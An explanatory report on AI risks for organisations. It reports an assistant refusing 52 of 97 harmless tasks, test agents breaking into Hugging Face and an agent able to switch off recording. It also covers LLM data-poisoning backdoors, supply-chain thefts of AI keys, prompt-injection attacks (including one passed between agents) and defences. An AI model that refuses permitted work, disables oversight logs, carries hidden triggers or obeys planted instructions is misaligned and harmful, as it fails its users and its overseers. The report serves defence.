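An attacker can also tamper with a model during training, which may affect every product later built on it. In data poisoning, the attacker plants false or crafted examples in the training data. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

An LLM learns a backdoor the same way it learns anything else. During training, it adjusts its weights to predict what comes next in the text. If a strange phrase appears in a few hundred documents and nonsense always follows it, the LLM learns to write nonsense after that phrase. No other document contains the phrase, so the rest of the training data doesn't weaken the association. Testers are unlikely to type the phrase by chance, so the LLM passes ordinary tests.

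Developers take much of their training text from the public web. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) cites research showing that attackers could tamper with widely used sources, such as Wikipedia, at low cost. Large models were thought to be safer because they learn from more text, so a few bad documents would make up a tiny share of it.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. The documents were designed to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked on models of every size with 250.

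Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's. If vulnerability depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to be as vulnerable as the smallest. A larger model trained on more of the web may therefore be easier to poison, because attackers have more places to plant documents and need to plant about the same number.

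However, the result doesn't mean that 250 documents could make a commercial chatbot dangerous. The leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Gibberish is also easy to teach, and more harmful behaviour may take more examples. Souly and colleagues didn't put these models through the later training, including safety training, that turns a raw LLM into an assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the model trained on more clean text.

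Souly and colleagues also taught two existing models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. But this time the researchers poisoned the data for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model. Developers usually choose this data themselves, so an outsider would have more trouble poisoning it.

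*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a harmful backdoor could survive later training. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to first train three small models, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing.

The attack survived. With the largest model, at 4 billion parameters, it succeeded on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was a kind of ordinary text that might already be on the target company's computers. It succeeded on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. On general tests, the poisoned models of this size scored 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%, so those tests did not reveal the problem.

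Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 tries at each prompt and counted the attack as successful if at least one try worked, so the 92.7% overstates the danger of any single encounter. If all the prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per try would be enough to produce that figure. The measure is appropriate for attackers who can wait while an agent meets the trigger repeatedly.

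The attack also used far more poisoned documents than the gibberish backdoor. It poisoned 0.1% of the data, which is about 500,000 documents by the paper's figures. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. The experiment shows that clean later training can't be relied on to remove a harmful backdoor, but it doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to cause harmful actions. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose with model size, from 13.1% for the smallest model to 92.7% for the largest. Whether that continues in models hundreds of times larger is unknown.

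Vendors who build on a poisoned model may inherit its backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), researchers took a model with a backdoor that made it reveal its confidential instructions, then fine-tuned it to sort news articles. The backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one without a backdoor. The vendor of a claims assistant could therefore fine-tune an LLM on its own clean records, test it thoroughly on ordinary claims and still sell a product that contains a backdoor planted by someone else.

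Distillation could spread a backdoor further. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) points out that people who use an outside model as a teacher often have no good way to check it for hidden behaviour. In the attack it considers, a very small number of training examples may contain the trigger.

All these backdoors come from laboratory experiments. A real attacker couldn't be sure which developers would collect his documents, and he might have to wait a long time for products built on the resulting models. One successful poisoning could give him a way into thousands of organisations, but if he chose a rare trigger, he would still have to get it to each victim's agent.

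### Suppliers that hold their customers' keys

Attackers have already used shared suppliers to steal from many organisations at once. Drift, a Salesloft product, runs the AI chatbot on many corporate websites. Customers often connected it to their accounts with Salesforce, which stores their sales and client records. Each connection used an access token, a digital key that lets one program use another without a password.

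In August 2025, hackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google security researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. The hackers searched the copied data for passwords and for keys to other services, including Amazon's cloud, so one theft could lead to another. CPO Magazine's *Hackers Steal OAuth Tokens via Salesloft Drift Integrations* reports that the attacks affected up to 700 Salesloft customers.

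Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August. Salesloft told customers that day to reconnect the two products, but according to Krebs on Security (2025), it did not mention the token theft. Salesloft also believed at first that only connections to Salesforce were at risk. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the hackers had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of accounts, and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as possibly stolen.

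A customer with excellent security of its own could still have lost data, because it had given Drift a key. The hackers didn't need to fool the chatbot or find a flaw in Salesforce. The theft would have worked much the same way if the chatbot had contained no AI, but such keys become more valuable when companies give AI products access to more of their data.

An attack on a widely used software package can also reach many organisations. LiteLLM helps companies manage their connections to LLMs from different providers, so it often has access to their keys for all those providers. On 24 March 2026, hackers published two malicious versions of it that stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* explains that the hackers had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing new versions. They used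 Trivy to obtain the credentials needed to publish under LiteLLM's name.

VPN Central's *LiteLLM PyPI breach exposed AI credentials* reports that the hackers altered only the packages that customers download, leaving LiteLLM's public source code clean. Inspecting the source code would therefore not have revealed the attack. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* describes how the attack was discovered because a bug in the malicious code crashed computers. A more careful hacker might have gone unnoticed for longer.

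Sources disagree about how long the malicious LiteLLM versions were available. HackerNoon's *I Spent 48 Hours Responding to the LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* gives about 45 minutes, from 10:39 to 11:25 UTC, while Red Sky Alliance gives about three hours. The longer figure seems more likely, because Integrity360's *When Security Scanners Become the Weapon* says researchers discovered the problem only at 11:48. Willison (2026) also gives a few hours in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*.

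People and programs download LiteLLM about 3.4 million times a day, which would be about 425,000 in three hours. The number of victims was probably much smaller, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly and many request a particular older version. None of these sources gives a reliable count of the organisations that lost keys.

OpenAI's test agents also reached a shared hub when they broke into Hugging Face. Many organisations download models and data from it, so an intruder able to alter those files could affect all those organisations.

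### The attacker's sum

Attacks that can reach many organisations are worth more to criminals, who can therefore afford to spend more on them. As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 firms and an attacker can make $10,000 from each one he breaks into. His method, or exploit, costs $2 million to develop and works on half the firms that use the system he designed it for.

Suppose an attacker spends $2 million on an exploit that has a 50% chance of working against each of 1,000 firms, and makes $10,000 from each firm he breaches. If all the firms use one system, he can expect to make 1,000 × $10,000 × 0.5 = $5 million, a profit of $3 million. If the firms are divided equally among ten systems and the exploit works on only one, he can expect to make $500,000 and lose $1.5 million overall. But the exploit may also work on the other nine systems, at a lower rate. If that rate is 20%, the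 other 900 firms bring in 900 × $10,000 × 0.2 = $1.8 million, and he makes a profit of $300,000.

| | From the first system | From the other nine | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared system | $5 million | none | $2 million | $3 million |
| Ten systems, no transfer | $0.5 million | $0 | $2 million | −$1.5 million |
| Ten systems, 40% transfer | $0.5 million | $1.8 million | $2 million | $0.3 million |

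If 1,000 firms share a system, a $2 million exploit that works against all of them costs the attacker $2,000 per firm. A small firm therefore can't count on being too unimportant to attack, even if no single firm would justify the full cost.

If k is the number of equally popular systems and t is the transfer rate, the general formula is

profit = $5 million × [t + (1 − t)/k] − $2 million

The attacker's income has a floor because adding more systems doesn't change the transfer rate. The variance of an average of correlated errors has a similar floor. At a transfer rate of 40%, his income never falls below $2 million, which is enough to cover his costs however many systems there are. With ten systems, he breaks even at a transfer rate of one-third.

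In the follow-up competition, the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 transferred at rates well above one-third, while those that beat Qwen3 VL almost never worked on the strongest models. An attacker should therefore be willing to pay more for an exploit that works on a robust system. With ten systems and a 60% transfer rate, an attacker could spend up to $3.2 million before making a loss, compared with $725,000 at a 5% transfer rate.

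Using different systems discourages an attacker only if breaking into each one is expensive. For attacks written as text, an estimate of $2 million per exploit is probably far too high. The 2025 competition paid less than $3 in prizes for each successful attack. That figure understates what an attacker would spend, because most of the participants' time was unpaid and a firm's own agent would be harder to study than a simulated one. But if an exploit cost $50,000, the attacker could develop a separate one for each of the ten systems for $500,000 in total and make a profit of $4.5 million, even if no exploit worked on more than one system.

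The sum also holds only if he can attack all 1,000 firms before anyone stops him. With one shared system and a $2 million exploit, he has to attack 400 firms to cover his costs. If the provider notices after 300 and blocks the method for everyone, he loses $500,000. He therefore has good reason to attack as many firms as possible at once. When the exploit transfers between ten systems, a fix by one provider protects only its own customers, and he can keep attacking the other providers' customers until those providers fix their systems too.

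## Would more varied systems be safer, and why do organisations not choose them?

If exploits are expensive and those for one system don't work on others, spreading 1,000 firms over ten systems can turn an attacker's profit into a loss. Security researchers have argued since 2003, initially about Microsoft Windows, over whether such variety is worth its cost, and much of that argument applies to AI.

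### The dispute over Windows

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's dominance was itself a security hazard. It cited estimates that Windows had well over 90% of its market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer, which copy themselves from one computer to the next, had spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same weaknesses. Spare computers protect an organisation against random faults, but not against an attack that can reach them all. Geer and colleagues argued that an organisation needs different kinds of computers and operating systems to protect itself against such an attack.

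They also explained why users stayed with Windows. Microsoft had tied its applications tightly to its operating system, and people who exchanged Office files with others needed Office themselves. A company that switched would bear the whole cost, but everyone still on Windows would share the benefit of having fewer machines that could infect theirs with a worm.

According to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker (2004), a popular product suffers more attacks because it is a more attractive target and because an infection spreads faster when most of the machines it tries are vulnerable. The blog calls this extra risk the "monoculture penalty". The buyer bears part of the penalty, so a firm has some selfish reason to choose a rarer product.

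The best-known reply came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell University. A 2007 workshop examined the risks of a US Air Force plan to run virtually the same software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), divides attacks into three classes. Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how a system is set up. Uniformity helps against these, because experts can design one configuration carefully and use it everywhere. Technology attacks exploit errors in the software itself, and uniformity makes them worse. Trust attacks exploit the trust that one system places in another. Variety can make these worse, because each additional kind of system gives attackers another way into the network.

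The workshop recommended going ahead with uniform software but adding automated diversity, which randomly rearranges a program's internal layout on each machine. The program behaves as before, but an attack that depends on one layout will probably fail on another. The failed attack usually crashes the program, so the organisation suffers an outage instead of a break-in. Microsoft had announced a version of this for Windows Vista in 2006, and Geer said in *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (CIO Insight, 2006) that he felt vindicated.

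In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) call the combination of uniform software and automated diversity a sensible defence. However, the workshop's advice relied on the belief that configuration mistakes were the most common way for attackers to get in, and its participants had no data to confirm this.

### The case for one well-guarded system

Schneier, who co-wrote the 2003 report, had softened his view by 2010. His *Software Monoculture* points out that computers with the same software still have different firewalls, settings and updates, which is partly why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also argues that two systems take more expertise to run than one, that two varieties are little better than one, and that a mixed network is open to attacks on any of its parts. Geer himself, in ACM Queue, found it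 puzzling whether making all computers alike helps or harms security.

The case for one well-guarded system also applies to AI. A large provider can pay specialists to look for attacks all year and can fix a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A shared system is also easier to audit. Hedden and Raghavan note that when firms use many algorithms, who gets hired depends on how those algorithms interact and on which firm chooses first, so discrimination is harder to trace.

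Schneier's claim that two varieties are little better than one holds within a single firm, which would have two systems to defend, but not across an industry. If half the firms use one system and half use another, each firm still has only one to defend, and an exploit that works on only one system reaches half as many victims.

### Applying the distinction to AI

Most outages are accidents, and using varied systems protects well against accidents if the providers also run their models on separate infrastructure. Claude and Grok may have shared some infrastructure when they failed together in September 2026.

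Automated diversity doesn't reduce shared errors, because rearranging a program's memory doesn't change its answers. Using another company's model helps only partly. Kim and colleagues found that models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, much as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed on the same inputs.

A transferable attack, such as a hidden instruction that works on several models, is closest to a technology attack, so variety should help, but probably less than in ordinary software, where many exploits depend on details that differ between programs. Hidden instructions exploit a tendency that all LLMs share to some extent, and in the 2026 competition the attacks that beat the most robust model often worked on the others too.

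The benefit of a second model also depends on how the firm combines their decisions. Suppose an attack works on each model 5% of the time, and an attack that works on one has a 40% chance of working on the other. If both models must approve a payment, the attacker succeeds 2% of the time. If either can approve it alone, the attacker succeeds 8% of the time, which is worse than the 5% for a single model.

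Using several suppliers makes a firm more vulnerable to trust attacks that rely on stolen supplier credentials. If each supplier has a 2% chance a year of losing its customers' keys, a firm with five independent suppliers has nearly a 10% chance a year of being exposed. If the firm manages all its suppliers through one tool, an attack on that tool, like the one on LiteLLM, can expose every key at once. Variety across an industry would still help, because each stolen set of keys would give access to fewer firms.

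### Why two firms would both choose the worse arrangement

Cost and convenience explain much of why firms choose the same products. Kleinberg and Raghavan add another reason that applies even if switching is free. In their model, two firms each have one job to fill. They hire in random order, each taking the highest remaining candidate on its list. A firm can make its own list independently or buy one from a vendor whose algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list.

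Suppose three candidates are worth $200,000, $100,000 and nothing to either firm. The Mallows model can describe imperfect judgement: a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates in the wrong order. Let the factor be 2 for each firm's own judgement. The correct ranking then has a weight of 8, the two rankings with one wrong pair have 4 each, the two with two wrong pairs have 2 each, and the reverse ranking has 1. The rankings that put the best candidate first have a combined weight of 12 out of 21, so each firm's own judgement does this 57% of the time. If the algorithm's factor is 2.2, it puts the best candidate first 60% of the time.

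The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its own judgement | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own judgement | $124,150 | $122,710 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $128,150 | $123,880 |

Each firm does better using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both firms therefore choose it and get $123,880 each, $270 less than if both had relied on their own judgement.

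The loss comes from the firm that hires second. When both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires first gains about $4,900 from the more accurate list. The other has to take the second name on that list, and gets about $5,440 less than it would if both firms had made their own lists. When the second firm makes its own list, it sometimes finds a good candidate whom the first firm overlooked.

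If one firm already uses the algorithm, the other gains $1,170 by adopting it too but costs the first firm $4,270. The two firms together do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses its own judgement, but the firm without the algorithm would always want to switch.

In this example, the trap exists only if the algorithm puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. Below that range, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does better with its own judgement. Above it, both firms do better when they share the algorithm than when they both use their own judgement.

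Kleinberg and Raghavan's general result needs two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate lists disagree about who is best, the first name on either list must still be better, on average, than the second name on that list.
- A firm that hires second must do better when the first firm used a less accurate list.

If both conditions hold, then for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that creates the trap. The Mallows model always meets both conditions, but other models of human error don't. In the Plackett-Luce model, sharing a list makes no difference to the second firm. In another model, with 15 candidates, the second firm does better with the shared list than with an equally accurate one of its own. The two-firm model also assumes that both firms value each candidate equally and that candidates accept any offer.

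Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate small losses, about 4% in an example with two firms and 0.2% in one with three. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) extends their model to any number of firms and sources of advice. It proves that selfish choices achieve at least half the best possible total value if no candidate has a negative value and, roughly, each source is more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If sources can be badly biased, the loss has no limit.

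In some constructed cases, the loss from sharing an algorithm is close to half. But in the worked examples the everyday loss is modest, so the stronger reasons for variety are the risks of rare joint failures and attacks.

### One algorithm made from many

Firms could also pool their information. If ten employers each estimate an applicant's value, each hiring decision normally uses only one of those estimates. A combined algorithm can average all ten and give every employer the result.

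Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring with 1,000 candidates. The combined algorithm led to the best hires, varied algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm came third. The simulation assumes that the algorithms make independent errors, which favours both combining and variety. If the errors were correlated, both approaches would help less.

Combining algorithms also helps with what Hedden and Raghavan consider perhaps the strongest objection to a shared one, that it may stop learning. If a shared algorithm underrates a certain kind of candidate and nobody hires them, it never receives the evidence that would correct it. In simulations of repeated hiring, varied algorithms learned more about which candidates were good than an ordinary shared one did. A combined algorithm learned about as much as the varied ones and led to better hires during the process.

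Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could build such a system in practice. One employer might use a personality test and another might look at candidates' social media, but a vendor may not find it worthwhile to do both. To include human judgement, the vendor would have to ask every hiring manager about every candidate, which would defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Their paper is about the quality of decisions, not outages or attacks. If every firm uses the same combined algorithm, an outage can still affect them all, and an attacker who takes it over reaches every firm. If the algorithm has ten parts and needs all of them to run, and each is independently down 1% of the time, it will be down nearly 10% of the time.

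### Training models to fail on different cases

A developer could instead try to train several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same person. In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) find that how far this is possible with a single dataset depends on why the models make mistakes.

Training more models on the same data won't help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose 1 in 1,000 good borrowers has an unusual work history, and a lender trains its models on 1,000 past borrowers. There is a 37% chance that the data include nobody like that, and all the models may then reject such people. The lender would need about 4,600 records to reduce the chance to 1%, and another 2,300 for each further tenfold reduction. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this kind of increase in the number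 of records needed.

Other mistakes come from random choices made during training, such as a model's starting weights. Retraining on the same data with new random choices can then help, if the training method is what computer scientists call replicable. This means that with the random choices held fixed, training on fresh data from the same source rarely changes the prediction. If q is one model's chance of being wrong about a person and ρ measures how often the prediction changes, then

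chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √ρ)^k

If q is below one-half, this holds for at least a share 1 − √ρ of the data sets the developer might draw. For example, if q is 5% and ρ is 0.0001, then for at least 99% of data sets, three models are all wrong at most 0.13% of the time. But the amount of data needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so making ρ ten times smaller takes about 100 times as much data.

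Giving each model its own data is usually cheaper. If three models make independent errors and each has a 5% chance of being wrong about someone, all three are wrong 1 time in 8,000. In a harder case, where each has an 80% chance of being wrong, all three are still wrong 51% of the time.

Using separate data helps less if the models share a foundation model. Suppose one foundation model in ten has a blind spot that gives each product built on it an independent 50% chance of misjudging a certain kind of claim, and products built on the other nine never misjudge it. A product built on a randomly chosen foundation model is wrong about such claims 5% of the time. Three products built on the same randomly chosen foundation model are all wrong 1.25% of the time, which is 100 times as often as if each product's foundation model were chosen separately.

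These theorems cover yes-or-no predictions, and Cohen and colleagues leave LLMs and other generative systems to future work. The results still suggest that a buyer who wants products with independent errors should ask what data and foundation model each one uses, because products with different brand names can share the same data or model.

### Which variety helps against which failure

| What the firm adds | Outage | Shared wrong answers | Attack that transfers | Stolen supplier keys |
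|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another company's model | Helps if it has separate infrastructure and spare capacity | Helps partly | Helps partly if both must approve, harms if either can | Harms, because another supplier holds keys |
| The same model on another cloud | Helps if the cloud fails, not if the developer withdraws the model | No help | No help | Harms, for the same reason |
| Another method, such as a fixed rule | Helps with simple cases | Helps if it uses different evidence | Helps most if it doesn't read the attacker's text | Limits what the thief can do, if he can't switch it off |
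| A person | Helps until staff are overwhelmed | Helps if she judges independently | Helps if she sees the action before it happens | Little help if the thief bypasses her |

A different method can be more valuable than a different brand of the same method. If an insurer's payment system blocks payments to any account that isn't on the policy, hidden instructions in a claim can't override the block. But two methods that both learn the same task from examples may share weaknesses, as different types of digit classifier did in Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow's tests.

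A human reviewer can find evidence that none of the models had, for example by phoning the claimant. But people also make correlated errors. Hedden and Raghavan cite research in which hiring managers overrated attractive candidates and underrated those with foreign accents. If a reviewer sees the model's recommendation before forming her own view, her errors may also become correlated with the model's.

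## What should an organisation do before it relies on an AI system?

A hypothetical lender shows how the precautions fit together. It has 80,000 customers and scores loan applications with a credit model bought from a vendor. It also plans to have an LLM agent answer the roughly 1,000 emails customers send each day. As the vendor supplies it, the agent can read every customer's account, send replies, move payment dates and change the bank details used for the lender's outgoing payments. The lender hasn't switched the agent on yet, so it can still change any of this.

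### Find out what the systems share

The lender first lists what each system needs to work. It asks its vendors which model and cloud company they use, and whether they hold keys to its customer records. It also asks the same questions of the vendor of a second email agent it is considering as a backup. Suppose they answer as follows.

| | Credit model | Email agent | Backup email agent |
|---|---|---|---|
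| Underlying model | Vendor's own | LLM from developer X | LLM from developer X |
| Cloud | Cloud 1 | Cloud 1 | Cloud 2 |
| Keys to customer accounts | No | Yes | Yes |

The lender would have three vendors, but a failure of Cloud 1 would stop loan decisions and email answers at the same time. The backup agent would keep working through that failure, but it would not help if developer X withdrew its model, as Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. It would also probably repeat many of the first agent's wrong answers and give thieves a second place to steal keys. The lender can now look for a backup that uses another developer's model, and keep that backup's keys inactive until it needs them.

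Vendors change their own suppliers, so the lender should ask for a contract term that requires them to announce a new model or cloud provider in advance. A small customer may not get this term, but it can at least repeat its questions every six months. For each item in the table, the lender should also write down what its staff would do if the item were unavailable for an hour, a day or a month. A service that stops for legal or commercial reasons may be gone for a month because no engineer is working to restore it.

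### Assume that someone will trick the agent

The email agent will read text from strangers all day, and some of it may contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that developers can reduce this risk but may never remove it, because LLMs don't separate data from instructions. He concludes that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for an LLM.

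He advises relying on safeguards that contain no LLM and restrict what the system can do. He also passes on a rule, from a discussion between two developers, that an LLM reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Anyone can email the lender, so by this rule its agent should have only a stranger's privileges. Taken literally, the rule would stop the agent from telling customers their own balance, because an email address is easy to fake.

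The lender can get round this by dividing the work, so that no single component reads untrusted text, holds private data and can send messages out:

1. An LLM reads the email and picks one of 12 categories, such as "balance" or "change of payment date". It can't see any accounts or send anything.
2. An ordinary program looks up the one account that matches the sender's address and fills in a template.
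3. The program sends the reply to the address on file, whatever the email asks for.

A hidden instruction can still make the LLM pick the wrong category, but it can no longer make the LLM reveal anything. If a stranger fakes a customer's email address, the real customer gets a puzzling message about her own balance. Emails that fit no category go to staff. The lender gives up some of what the vendor advertised, since the agent no longer writes free-form answers on its own.

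Restricting access can matter far more than making the LLM harder to fool. Suppose an attacker's email has a 0.5% chance of success, the lowest rate for any model in the 2026 competition described earlier. If the agent can search all 80,000 accounts, each email exposes 400 accounts on average. If it can reach only one account, the same success rate exposes an average of 0.005 accounts per email.

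The lender requires a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as paying out a loan or changing the account it goes to. If 30 emails a day lead to such an action and each check takes four minutes, approvals take two hours of staff time a day. Requiring approval for all 1,000 emails would take about 67 hours a day, and staff would probably start approving without reading. The reviewer should see the old and new account numbers and the customer's original email. The agent's summary isn't enough, because an attacker who controls the agent can control the summary too.

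The lender can also delay an irreversible action to leave time to cancel it. It might wait 48 hours before making the first payment to a new account, and tell the customer about the change through her old contact details.

### How well defences work against a determined attacker

If the vendor says its agent has a defence that stops almost every prompt injection, the lender should ask how the vendor tested it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original tests, but those tests typically used fixed lists of known attacks, or automated attacks that were not designed with the defence in mind.

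Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested defences against attackers that could adapt. A program tried an attack, changed it based on the defended model's response, and tried again. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
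|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark which text to trust, or repeat the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter out text that looks like an attack | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another filter | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

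The defences Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in a standard test, and Meta SecAlign let through 2%. On a selection of the tasks, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded on every task.

These attackers had advantages that a criminal writing to the lender might lack. They had plenty of computing power, and the automated attacks on filters received the filter's confidence score after every attempt. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed, but they are good evidence that a determined one can get through. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful because they are easy to install and block some unsophisticated attacks. The lender can reasonably buy a filter, but it shouldn't give the agent more permissions because it has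 one.

### A design that separates control from data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) proposes a different kind of defence, called CaMeL, which uses two LLMs. The first turns the user's request into a plan, written as a short program, and never sees outside text. The second reads the outside text but can't use tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from, and applies security rules before each action. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that these rules can, for example, block a message if a hidden instruction changes the recipient's address.

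The lender's plan for a change of payment date might be to extract the new date from the email, check that the loan allows it, move the payment and reply to the address on file. A hidden instruction could change the date that the second LLM extracts, but it couldn't add a step that forwards the customer's records. An attacker can still steer the software towards any branch in the plan, so every branch has to be safe. CaMeL suits email less well than requests typed by an employee, because the plan has to exist before either LLM has read the email, so the lender would need a plan for each of its 12 categories.

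CaMeL's protection makes agents somewhat less useful. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that agents using it completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test, compared with 84% for agents without it. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (October 2026), Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues found a larger loss of usefulness when they tested systems in which a lead agent passes work to specialised agents. They also found a gap in the protection.

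An attack can still get through when one agent passes its output to another. Suppose one agent summarises the customer's email and a second updates her account. The second treats the summary as an instruction from its user, so a command hidden in the email can reach it as if the lender had written it. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with three agents, each using CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and an instruction planted in the database made the last agent email the details to an outsider as well. Their remedy sends instructions and outside data through separate channels, and software keeps anything from a tool out of the instruction channel.

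| | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (12.9% without CaMeL) | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Change in tasks completed, five models | −21.6 points | −24.8 points |
| Change in tasks completed, two strongest models | −13.4 points | about −14 points |

The first row comes from a multi-agent version of AgentDojo and the other two from a separate set of 112 professional tasks. Nearly all of the 12.9% comes from two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5% of them. Fable also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, so it may have seemed safer partly because it did less.

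On these figures, a lender with a leading model would give up 13 points of task success for almost no extra safety. But the attacks came from a fixed list, and Nasr and colleagues showed that a low score on such a list can be poor evidence of safety. Peters-Gill and colleagues give the same warning about GPT-5.5's perfect score. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, so it should hold up better against new attacks.

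Whether the lender needs CaMeL depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If the agent only picks a template, there is little for CaMeL to protect. If the lender later wants an agent that moves money without a person's approval, it would need a design like CaMeL, and losing 13 points would be a reasonable trade-off.

### Check models, data and packages before using them

The lender should test the credit model on its own past loans before relying on the vendor's accuracy figures. Hospitals that used Epic's sepsis model needed very different alert thresholds to catch the same share of cases, and a credit score may vary in the same way between different lenders' customers. If a test on 400 past loans finds an error rate of 5%, the margin of error is about two percentage points either way, which is precise enough to reveal a badly unsuitable model. The lender should also compare approval rates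 between groups within each type of loan, because the pymetrics audit showed how an average can hide unequal treatment.

The email agent draws on a model and on documents such as the lender's policies and the vendor's instructions to the LLM. Anyone who can edit these documents can change every answer. The lender therefore stores them where the agent can't change them, lets only a few named people edit them, and keeps earlier copies.

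Software packages need a different check. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for a few hours at most, so a rule to wait a week before installing any new version would have kept them out. Checking that the package came from LiteLLM's account would not have helped, since the hackers had stolen the credentials for publishing it. Waiting can also delay repairs to weaknesses that attackers are already using, so the lender needs someone who reads the security notices and can make an exception.

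None of these checks would reliably find a backdoor with a rare trigger, so the lender's main protection against one is the limits it has already put on the agent.

### Limit queries and keep records

The lender's website lets people check whether they would qualify for a loan. If the model is logistic, has 30 features and returns an exact probability, a stranger could copy it with 31 queries. The lender therefore shows only "likely" or "unlikely", which can raise the number of queries needed 100-fold, to 3,100. It also limits each person to five checks a day. One account would need 620 days to copy the model, but 100 accounts would need only about six. The limit slows copying and makes it easier to notice if someone looks for many accounts submitting suspiciously regular combinations of income and debt.

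Limits also help with the email agent. An attack that works 0.5% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 200 attempts. If the agent handles no more than five emails a day from any sender and passes the rest to staff, an attacker needs 40 days to make 200 attempts from one address, but can make them faster by using many addresses.

David C points out that an attacker will probably have to refine his method, so a log of failed tool calls could reveal an attack early. The lender should record each email, the LLM's output, the model version and every action the agent attempted, including those the software blocked. In the divided design, the LLM has no legitimate reason to request a customer's account, so even one such request should trigger an alert.

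The records will contain customers' private details and possibly the attacker's instructions. Few people should have access to them, and an AI agent that reads them shouldn't be able to switch off recording, as the agent in Check Point's story apparently could.

### Introduce changes slowly and keep a way back

Updating either model can suddenly change its answers, so the lender first tests the new version on a few hundred old emails with known correct answers. It then sends the new version a small share of incoming emails while staff check every reply.

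That share shouldn't be too small. If the new version mishandles 2% of emails, staff need to check about 150 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A large company might start with 1% of its traffic, but for this lender that is ten emails a day, so the check would take 15 days. At 10%, it would take a day and a half.

Mistakes by the credit model take months to appear because borrowers don't default immediately. The lender can run the new version alongside the old one without acting on the new scores, and have an experienced underwriter examine the applications where the two disagree. This can reveal, for example, that the new version has started refusing most self-employed people, but it won't establish which version is right about each borrower.

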